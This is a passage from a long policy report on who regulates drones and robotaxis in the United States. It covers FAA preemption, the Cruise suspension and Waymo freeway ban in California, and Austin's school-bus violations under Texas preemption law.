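However, the Fifth Circuit went further than it needed to. It wrote that the FAA had never pursued national uniformity or exclusivity in drone regulation, although the FAA claims exclusive federal authority over safety in the guidance the court had just quoted. The law firm Wiley objected in *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments* that the court had misread the guidance, and the objection has some force. The FAA's example was a restriction that still let drones pass overhead at higher altitudes. The Texas bans cover nearly all the altitudes where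 small drones may fly, so journalists, who have no exemption, have almost no room to fly above the site.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2024. The petition, as summarized in SCOTUSblog's *National Press Photographers Association v. Higgins* (2024), raised only free-speech and vagueness claims, so we can't infer the Court's view of preemption from the refusal. In June 2026 the Court also declined to hear a challenge to a Michigan law against hunting with drones, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Hunting Company's Challenge To Anti-Drone Law* (2026). The Court has therefore still not decided how far states' power over drones extends.

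### The federal rule for longer flights

Judge Young struck down Newton's line-of-sight rule in 2017. More than nine years later, the FAA still requires ordinary commercial drone pilots to keep their aircraft in sight unless they get special approval. This requirement prevents most drone delivery and makes it hard to inspect a long pipeline by drone.

Delivery companies have had to use a system designed for small airlines. Gayed (2026) explains in an investor newsletter, *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule*, that a company needs an air carrier certificate and then exemptions from rules written for aircraft with pilots aboard, such as those on fuel reserves and crew medical standards. According to the FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026), seven drone operators have such certificates.

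The FAA's proposed replacement, called Part 108, would let qualified companies fly beyond the operator's sight under standard conditions. These include getting approval for the area in which they plan to fly and generally staying below 400 feet, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025). Operators with larger fleets or aircraft would face further safety and training requirements.

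Congress had told the FAA to propose the rule by September 2024. The agency published the proposal on August 7, 2025, which set a deadline of December 7, 2026, for the final rule. President Trump had asked for the final rule sooner, within 240 days of a June 2025 executive order, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2025). The FAA sent its final draft to the White House for review on July 10, 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the review was still going on as of December 3, four days before the deadline.

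The rule's final text is not public, so people outside the government don't yet know how it treats state and local law. SkyTrade's *FAA Part 108 explained for local communities*, a guide from a company in the drone business, says cities should expect many more drones but no new powers. If that is right, local control over hub sites will matter more once the rule takes effect, because companies will no longer need a separate waiver for each new operation.

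### Local police and threatening drones

Congress has recently given local governments more authority to disable dangerous drones. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* recounts that the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security have had this power since 2018. The military and the Department of Energy have similar powers. Before the change, local police had no such power, and an officer who shot down a drone or seized control of it risked breaking federal laws against destroying aircraft and intercepting communications.

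The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, exempts trained state and local officers from those laws in some circumstances, according to Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026). Federal agencies acknowledged that their own resources were not sufficient. By June 20, 2026, they had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around World Cup venues in the United States, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026).

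The new power comes with close federal supervision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes the interim rule that took effect on July 1, 2026. A police agency needs one federal certificate to detect and track drones and another to disable them. It may use only technology that federal agencies have approved, and it must report on its operations. The authority expires at the end of 2031, according to a Federal Communications Commission order (FCC, 2026).

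Even so, the wireless industry's trade group, CTIA, has asked the commission to reconsider its part of the arrangement. CTIA argues that jamming a drone could interrupt lawful communications nearby, which would be a spillover from local enforcement. It also argues that Congress never exempted local police from the federal ban on interfering with licensed radio signals. It wants the commission to start with a small, closely monitored trial.

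The act covers credible threats to people, facilities and large events. It does not let a city decide which drones may fly, and it does not help a resident who complains that delivery drones pass over the house all day.

### Has federal control made drones safer?

The case for national flight rules is stronger than the case for national rules on taxi drivers. A drone can cross several towns in minutes, and if it hits a helicopter, most of the victims may live elsewhere. Different altitude limits in each town could cause accidents. Federal control has also produced national safety measures no city could have organized, including a requirement that most drones broadcast their identity and location.

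It is harder to show how much this has improved safety. Gayed reports an FAA figure of 2.2 million commercial flights that used drone traffic management services, but assessing safety would also require the number of injuries and near misses, and a comparison with another system. The Newton case doesn't provide that comparison either, because the city council was mainly trying to protect privacy and the court did not consider whether the rules prevented accidents.

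The FAA itself has not resolved some basic safety questions. Under the proposed Part 108, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some areas, though not near airports or over the most crowded places. The agency reopened public comment on this in January 2026. As Ryan notes, a later report by the Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed aircraft and drones will communicate with and avoid each other. If the agency gets this wrong, the mistake will apply nationwide, and under the FAA's view of the law, no city could protect itself with a stricter flight rule.

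Removing local vetoes also did not make deployment quick. Congress ordered the integration of drones in 2012, and the FAA granted its first exemptions in 2014 and issued general rules for small drones in 2016. According to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the FAA started work on longer flights more than four years before the 2025 proposal. The FAA defends its gradual approach by saying that small early operations supplied the data for its safety rules. Some of the delay was probably useful caution, but the missed deadlines suggest that not all of it was. Either way, a company waiting for permission could not get it from another government.

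Federal control is worst at handling local harms such as noise, especially near a busy hub, and cameras over back gardens. State privacy and trespass laws cover some of these harms, but mostly after the event and one incident at a time. A single overflight may do too little harm to support a lawsuit, even though two hundred a day could change what it is like to live on a street. *Causby* could help in an extreme case, because the Court considered how often the planes flew over as well as how low, though the family in that case had to lose its business before it had a claim.

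## California's orders against Cruise and Waymo

California decides whether robotaxis may drive on its roads, unlike drone flights, which the FAA controls. The state has twice used this power against a leading company. In October 2023 it ordered Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to stop running cars without a driver anywhere in the state. In November 2026 it ordered Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to keep its driverless cars off the freeways. San Francisco had complained about both companies' cars since at least January 2023 but had no power to stop them.

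### Two state permits and no local veto

A company needs permission from two state agencies before it can sell rides in a driverless car. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers, under the same authority over charter vehicles that it used to license Uber.

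An applicant tells the DMV which conditions its cars can handle, including the area, road types and weather. It needs a new approval before it adds a city or starts using freeways. The DMV must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. The rules do not define that phrase, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out, so the department has a lot of discretion. The commission then reviews a passenger safety plan, which covers, for example, how riders find the right car and what happens if someone threatens them during a trip. The commission leaves driving safety to the DMV.

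Local governments can comment on an application, as anyone can, but they cannot refuse it. San Diego's transit agency protested in early 2026 when Waymo asked to expand. It argued that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, that robotaxis would hurt the taxi trade, and that cities should have a say in whether the service came. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) dismissed the protest without deciding whether the agency was right. Under the commission's procedures, a protest cannot rest on policy objections if the company's request follows rules the commission has already made. The commission's staff referred the agency to the DMV on road safety and to a separate rulemaking on local control, and approved the expansion on August 14.

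Waymo had pointed out in its reply that the commission had already declined to give cities a veto, because local vetoes would create a patchwork of rules. The company also had 29 letters of support, including some from organizations of blind people, cycling groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Its approved territory grew to 18 counties, where most Californians live. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, saw "really no downside" to the expansion.

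San Diego's complaint about trolleys shows a weakness in the two-agency system. The DMV asks whether a car is likely to hurt someone, and the commission asks whether its passengers are safe. A robotaxi that sits on the tracks for twenty minutes may strand hundreds of people without hurting anyone, so neither agency's test covers the problem very well.

### What San Francisco reported in 2023

San Francisco had run into the same difficulty three years earlier. In January 2023 its county transportation authority wrote to the commission, asking it to reject Waymo's request to sell rides throughout the city. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a committee hearing, the authority wrote that people had called 911 about driverless cars that drove erratically or stopped in traffic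 lanes for anywhere from a few minutes to hours. It added that the stops clustered downtown, on transit and bicycle routes, and on the small share of streets where most of the city's serious crashes happen.

By early August, the fire department's own log listed 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars had interfered with its work, for example by blocking fire engines or driving into emergency scenes.

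These records did not show how often human drivers got in the way of fire engines, or how many miles the robotaxis had driven. The city also thought it was missing most of the stops, because these tended to happen late at night, when few people were around to report them. Only the companies had complete data, and the state did not require them to report stalled cars. According to the committee paper, the DMV learned of such stops from social media and the news.

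On August 10, 2023, the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma, who voted no, wanted to know more about the effect on first responders before deciding.

Within days, several Cruise cars froze at intersections, others blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV could suspend or revoke Cruise's permit, but its rules contained no smaller penalty. The agency persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

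### The crash and the suspension

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured but survived. An engineering firm that Cruise hired later found that the car tried to pull over because it had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

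Cruise met with DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video its officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. It normally had to give 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit, but the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* let it act at once if a company had misrepresented safety information or if the cars were "not safe for the public's operation". The DMV cited both grounds. Under a separate rule on testing permits, it also found that Cruise's testing posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that safety required an immediate suspension.

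Cruise denied hiding anything. A law firm it hired concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end. The firm found no plan to deceive the regulators. It also found that the staff had failed to mention the dragging aloud, and it blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude toward regulators. Even by the firm's account, the DMV had to decide whether the cars were safe without knowing about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash.

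Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service in every other city, although no other state had ordered it to. In November 2024 it admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA, the federal vehicle regulator, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for the false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise never regained its California permit to operate without a driver.

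San Francisco's broader worry looks justified. Its reports described cars that handled unusual situations badly, and on October 2 a Cruise car misread an unusual situation and made it much worse. But the city had mostly warned about cars blocking streets and fire engines, and nobody had predicted a crash like this one. Cruise was also already testing driverless cars in the city before the August vote, so a local veto over paid rides alone might not have kept this car off the street.

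### What the state changed afterward

San Francisco sued the commission in December 2023 over its approval of Waymo, but the state has since approved three expansions of Waymo's service area. Other opponents of the first expansion asked the full commission to overturn its staff's approval, but the commission upheld it in June 2024.

State Senator Dave Cortese's SB 915 would have let cities write their own rules for robotaxis, including limits on the number of cars. The Senate passed it in 2024, but the Assembly did not. Lawmakers instead passed AB 1777, which gave police and firefighters more ways to deal with driverless cars and left the state in charge of permits.

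The DMV incorporated that law into a larger set of rules, which it adopted on April 28, 2026, two and a half years after the Cruise crash. The table compares the new rules with the earlier ones, using the committee paper and the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| | Rules in 2023 | Rules adopted in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate suspension | For misrepresenting safety information, or if the DMV judged the cars unsafe for the public | For misrepresenting safety information, or if the DMV finds an "imminent hazard" |
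| Smaller penalties | None, unless the company agreed | Limits on fleet size, area, road type, weather or hours; a human in the car |
| Traffic violations | No driver for police to ticket | Police can send the company a notice of noncompliance |
| Emergencies | Company must give police a plan for dealing with its cars | More detailed plan; calls answered within 30 seconds; local officials can order cars out of an area |
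| Stalled cars | No reports from deployed fleets | Quarterly reports, including whether a car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks |

The DMV can also act immediately on a few other grounds, such as an open federal recall of the driving software. An "unreasonable risk" that falls short of an imminent hazard still requires 30 days' notice. A company that receives an immediate order can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the order stays in force while it waits. The DMV's director or one of the department's officers runs the hearing. This procedure favors speed over the company's chance to defend itself. That is reasonable if cars are endangering people now, but a company can lose weeks of business over a mistaken order.

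The notices for traffic violations are weak because the rules set no fine and no number of notices at which a company would lose its permit. A human driver who ran a red light would face a fine and, after enough violations, the loss of a license. After stopping an autonomous car, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The notices should at least give the DMV a record of violations that no longer depends on viral videos.

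Local officials gained one power to exclude robotaxis. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone around an incident. The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, and no others may enter until the incident is over. City councils still cannot permanently keep the cars away from a place such as a fire station.

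### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Freeways make long trips much faster, but a mistake at highway speed is more dangerous, especially near a road crew.

On April 11 and 19, 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones a total of six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo had to file for the recall. A company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made some operational changes. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes one rider who wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police, and that he had "felt utterly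 helpless".

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on June 8 to issue a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 of its vehicles that could use a freeway without a driver. Waymo said its software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company owned all the recalled vehicles, and by June 29 it had remotely updated the software in every car that could drive without a human aboard. Public freeway rides began returning in late July.

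On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both paid rides and testing, effective November 11. It called the cars an "imminent hazard", a finding its new rules require before it can impose an immediate restriction. The public learned of the order six days later, when a newspaper reported it. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones*, quotes the DMV's explanation that the cars had kept entering construction zones "despite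 a prior restriction and corrective actions" after the May incidents.

Waymo replied that the incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It called them "largely isolated incidents" and said it was working with officials to get its cars back on the freeway. It also reports far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. That record is relevant to whether robotaxis are safer overall, but the DMV was asking how they drive near road crews on the freeway, and a fleet that is very safe on average could still endanger those crews.

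The recall had evidently not solved the problem, but it may have reduced it. Waymo reported 13 construction-zone entries in April and May, and the DMV cited three in November. Comparing the two periods requires knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they met in each, and neither figure is public. The software update also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That may explain why the update did not help on Interstate 280, where the police were slowing ordinary traffic.

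Under the order, the DMV decides when Waymo's cars can return, and it must first be satisfied that they can reliably recognize construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on the freeway. In the spring, Waymo stopped its cars, wrote a fix and chose when to return. Federal law required it to report and remedy the defect, but NHTSA did not have to approve the new software first. By early December, there had been no report of the DMV lifting the order, and the department had given no timetable.

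The DMV's new power to restrict only part of a service probably made the decision easier. Waymo could continue on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week nationwide. Under the 2023 rules, the DMV would have had to either suspend the whole deployment permit or ask Waymo to stop voluntarily, as it had asked Cruise to shrink its fleet. A regulator that can impose smaller penalties might use one when it should suspend the permit. Here, though, a freeway ban was appropriate because the hazard was mostly confined to freeways.

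### One state's order, five markets

Waymo responded by pausing driverless freeway rides everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's regulators have no authority. Nusca (2026) reports in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that the company continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Cruise had also stopped nationwide after losing its California permits.

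Both companies had good reasons to stop everywhere. A company that runs similar software in every city has trouble arguing that a fault is dangerous in San Francisco but acceptable in Phoenix. If a car had killed a road worker in Arizona a week after California's order, a jury would probably have heard about the order. As a result, one state's regulator in effect stopped a service in three other states without consulting them.

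Spillovers like this usually count against local control, but this one may have done more good than harm. Road workers in Arizona gained some protection that their own state had not ordered, while riders there lost a faster trip. The effect depended on Waymo's choice, because the company could have kept driving on freeways outside California. It also depended on the hazard being in the software, since a California order about a badly designed intersection would have had little effect in Miami.

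After the order, San Diego transportation officials again asked for more local control, citing the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026). A city veto would have added little on the freeways, which the state runs and the Highway Patrol polices, but it is much more relevant to trolley stations.

### From San Francisco's fire log to a federal letter

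The problem that San Francisco's firefighters recorded in 2023 continued after Cruise was gone. During a blackout on December 20, 2025, traffic signals failed across the city, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that it take its cars off the streets. Waymo has since updated its software to handle dark signals better.

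By then, San Francisco's dispatchers and firefighters saw the cars every day and knew which streets and situations caused trouble, but they could not change the software or limit the fleet. The same was true in Texas, according to *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, a news report from April 2026. Both states keep control of robotaxis at the state level, so local departments can generally only ask the companies for changes.

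Waymo disputes that it ignores such requests. It told the same outlet that it had trained more than 35,000 emergency responders in person and that their feedback had led to improvements. *Waymo robotaxi first responder tuv sud analysis* (2024) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, concluded in December 2024 that Waymo's program for first responders "meets industry standards". The review is useful evidence that Waymo had sensible procedures, but it did not assess the cars' record at real emergencies. The 53-minute hold a year later suggests that the procedures did not work well when hundreds of cars needed help at once.

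California had more power than San Francisco but was slow to use it. The state could suspend a permit over interference at any time if it judged the danger serious enough. It negotiated a smaller Cruise fleet in August 2023, passed AB 1777 a year later, and required companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds starting in July 2026. By then, the city had been reporting the problem for about three and a half years.

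The federal government publicly took up the issue that same month, when NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless car developers on July 8, 2026. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* quotes his finding of "a clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares and flashing lights. He wrote that emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency". The agency would meet with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

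The letter named no companies or incidents. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described Waymo as the obvious target because it was running driverless cars in 11 cities and had been involved in several prominent incidents. In late May, local media reported that a Waymo car had partly blocked fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in Dallas. Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter, according to Carrier Management (2026).

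NHTSA could tell San Francisco's firefighters little about the hazard that they didn't already know, but it could add a national view. A fire department in Dallas knows about its own blocked trucks but not about those in San Francisco or Austin. NHTSA could also address the software in every state at once and order a recall if a company did nothing. But the letter set no penalties or new rules. In late July, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how driverless cars deal with first responders, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

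The federal delay probably came partly from NHTSA's reporting rules, which require companies to report crashes but not cases where a car blocks an ambulance without touching it. California's new quarterly reports on stalled cars could fill some of that gap if the DMV shares them with federal officials and the cities where the cars stopped.

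## Robotaxis in Austin and Nashville, where cities may not regulate them

San Francisco could complain to a state agency with the power to suspend a robotaxi company, but Austin had no such agency to turn to until May 2026. A 2017 Texas law barred cities and state agencies from regulating self-driving vehicles, and Tennessee passed a similar ban on local rules the same year. When Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses in Austin in 2025, the school district had the incidents on video, but Texas did not yet require robotaxi companies to hold an authorization that the state could suspend.

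### What the two states' laws forbid

The Texas law, Senate Bill 2205, took effect on September 1, 2017. The original text of the Texas Transportation Code's *Section 545.452. Subchapter and Department Govern Exclusively* (2019) barred cities and state agencies from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on how self-driving vehicles operate. (A franchise is permission to run a business on the city's streets, such as many cities grant to taxi companies.) The wording is broad enough to rule out a city permit, a limit on the number of cars or a ban near schools. Companies still had to insure and register their cars and obey traffic laws, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*.

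Tennessee's Automated Vehicles Act likewise prevents local governments from regulating self-driving cars. Nashville could not stop Waymo's arrival, according to the Nashville Scene, but it can still fine the cars for traffic offenses.

Texas replaced ride-hailing rules that Austin had already written. But Texas and Tennessee decided who would regulate robotaxis three years before Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public, in Phoenix, when no one yet knew what problems the cars would cause.

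By September 2023, about 125 self-driving vehicles from three companies were operating in Austin, and residents and first responders were reporting dangerous encounters with them. Austin's transportation director said state law prevented the city from regulating the vehicles, according to Axios' *Complaints mount as robotaxis roll through Austin streets* (2023).

In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* lifted the ban on regulation by state agencies but kept the one on cities. A company now needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. It must also file a plan with the state police agency for how first responders should deal with its cars, according to TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026). Each car must have insurance, registration and a device that records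 data for use after a crash, and must be able to obey traffic laws and reach a safe condition if its driving system fails.

TxDMV can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorization. Local police can enforce traffic laws but have no say over the authorization. The authorization requirement took effect on May 28, 2026. Five days later, nine months after Austin's school-bus problem began, TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced a public complaint process.

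### The school buses in Austin

Every state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Austin's school district, which is a separate government from the city, put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who fail to stop. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. The news led Austin's district to search its video, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo, but the cameras had recorded several passing stopped buses.

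On October 29 the district wrote to Waymo about 12 violations and asked it to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The next day Waymo decided to issue a software fix, and it updated all the affected cars between November 5 and 17.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It designs its cars to get out of the way of buses. An August software release had changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the system sometimes wrongly classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

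Austin ISD wrote again on November 20. Its letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that updates were in place. In one, the car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

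Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating", the district's police chief told WSMV (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). Complying would have been expensive, since the request covered more than eight hours a day and both rush hours. When reporters asked about the federal investigation, Waymo cited its overall record, which it described as a fivefold reduction in injury-related crashes compared with human drivers. But the district was concerned about stopped school buses, which the cars were passing illegally more than once a week.

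Some cars did not have the correction until November 17, so the five violations after November 5 do not show that it had failed. But the violations continued, and Waymo had received its 20th citation by December 1, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo* (2025). In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, and two or three more violations followed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported a total of 24 by mid-January.

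One of these later violations resulted from human error. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus on East Oltorf Street and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The November software correction could not have prevented the assistant's error.

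Human drivers in Austin pass stopped school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, so Waymo accounted for a tiny share of the violations. Nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, so the two groups' violation rates can't be compared. No Waymo hit a child in these incidents. The correction seems to have helped. The district recorded about 1.5 Waymo violations a week before its November letter and five in the eight weeks after it, although schools were closed for part of that time. The district had issued at least 25 citations by late April, and Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received none since March.

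### The federal investigations

NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17, 2025, because of the Atlanta video. It knew of only that one incident, but because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, it judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that earlier ones were likely. Austin's records then gave the agency much more evidence. Four days after the district's second letter, NHTSA official Tanya Topka asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had stopped driving during school bus hours or planned to.

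Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. The recall covered software that Waymo had finished installing in November, so it did not change the cars. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the district had issued, so the fault may not explain all the violations.

On January 23, 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own inquiry. The board investigates accidents and recommends safety changes but cannot order them. It published preliminary findings on March 3, and the inquiry was still open in November.

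On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents in Austin's records happened before then. NHTSA may be counting incidents from other cities or from Waymo's data, but outsiders cannot reconcile the two accounts because NHTSA has kept its total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

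### Nashville's first months

Waymo opened to the public in Nashville on April 7, 2026, in an area of about 60 square miles that includes Broadway, a crowded downtown street of music bars. The city had set up an online page for complaints about self-driving cars, which received about 33 early on, according to Hoodline's *Broadway Cop Jumps Into Rogue Robotaxi to Unclog Nashville Gridlock* (2026), and later more than 50.

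In the incident in Hoodline's headline, a police officer climbed into a stuck Waymo on Broadway and moved it. Residents also filmed cars stopping in intersections and attempting restricted turns. Autokaam, a small automotive site, reports that one car appeared to ignore a school bus and drive through a crosswalk. The complaints are too few and too varied to show how safe the service is, but the types of problems closely resemble those in Austin and San Francisco.

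The Nashville mayor's office declined to comment on the service and cited the state's preemption law. The city's transportation department has talked with Waymo and says it will account for self-driving cars in its downtown plan. City leaders were unsure whether an officer could ticket a car with no driver. State lawmakers worked with Waymo on a new law that lets police do so, according to NewsChannel 5's *Police in Nashville can now issue Waymo traffic citations under new law*.

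### How long each route took

A city without the power to regulate robotaxis can still keep and publish records, write tickets, negotiate with the company and complain to a federal agency. Austin has tried all of these. The table shows how long the main efforts took to change what the cars did.

| Step | Began | Result | Time to a change in the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| School district reports violations to Waymo | October 29, 2025 | New software in every affected car by November 17 | 19 days for a partial fix; up to five months until citations stopped |
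| School district asks Waymo to stop at bus hours | November 20, 2025 | Waymo refuses | No change |
| NHTSA investigates school-bus violations | October 17, 2025 | Recall on December 10, for software already installed | 31 days at most, if the investigation prompted the new software |
| NTSB investigates | January 23, 2026 | Inquiry still open in November 2026 | No change attributed to it |
| Police notice cars failing to follow officers' hand signals | July 2023 | Recall in November 2026 | More than three years |

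The first and third rows overlap, so neither the district nor NHTSA can take all the credit for the November software. Waymo's engineers had also noticed in October that the cars were passing buses more often.

The slow case was potentially more dangerous. Since mid-2023, Austin police had seen that the cars followed traffic lights more reliably than officers' directions. On March 1, 2026, after a mass shooting on West Sixth Street, a Waymo stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance, which had to find another route. Four or five more Waymos then lined up at an intersection with ambulances behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave them through, but the cars moved only after someone reached Waymo's remote staff. City officials told a council hearing that the first blockage had not affected patient care, the Austin Chronicle reported. In late November, Waymo recalled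 all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The quality of the evidence probably explains some of this difference. Each school-bus violation was recorded on video with a time, and each clearly broke state law. The city's public dashboard had collected 248 reports from city departments and callers by April 2026, but the city does not verify them, so a company or regulator can easily dismiss them. The dashboard is still better than no record at all, and the Dallas Observer (2026) found no similar record in Dallas. Running the dashboard takes staff time, and a member of Austin's Downtown Commission complained to KVUE that the companies should be doing more of this work themselves.

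Tickets are more useful as evidence than as punishment. At $300 each, 25 school-bus citations come to $7,500, a trivial sum for Waymo. Many tickets are also for minor violations, as CarScoops reports in *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026).

Negotiation works only as long as the company does what it agreed to do. Austin expected companies to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet from a major emergency, but on the night of the shooting Waymo's exclusion zone was much smaller. California, which can restrict a company's permit, barred Waymo from its freeways within a week of that November's construction-zone incidents.

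### The case for statewide rules

With a single state authorization, a company can enter Dallas or Houston without negotiating new rules in each city, so people there get the service sooner. Axios' *Writing robotaxi rules in real time* (2026) says the growing mix of federal, state and local rules could be the next major obstacle to expansion. If Waymo's cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, slower expansion also means more injuries. In Waymo's launch announcement (2026), Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, welcomed the company and described the state as a leader in "finding innovative solutions to transportation challenges".

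Statewide rules also stop a city from protecting its existing drivers at passengers' expense. In Minneapolis, some council members want to require a human monitor in the driver's seat, citing both safety and possible job losses among Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Paying someone to sit in every car would remove most of the financial benefit of automation, so the rule could work as a ban.

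State legislatures face the same pressure, though. Unions have helped defeat robotaxi bills in many states, and a Tennessee state senator, Becky Massey, introduced a bill that would require a licensed human driver in every commercial self-driving vehicle. The legislature deferred it to the next session. Drivers' groups can still lobby when the decision moves to the state, but they have to win over more legislators.

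The argument for one permit is also a weaker reason to ban every local rule. A temporary limit near school-bus stops, for example, would mostly require Waymo to reroute its cars rather than redesign them. Texas could keep its single authorization and still require TxDMV to answer a school district's safety complaint within a few days. The department can now restrict a service in response to such a complaint, a power it lacked when Austin's school district was asking Waymo to stop.

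## New York, Boston and Washington: the cost and benefit of keeping robotaxis out

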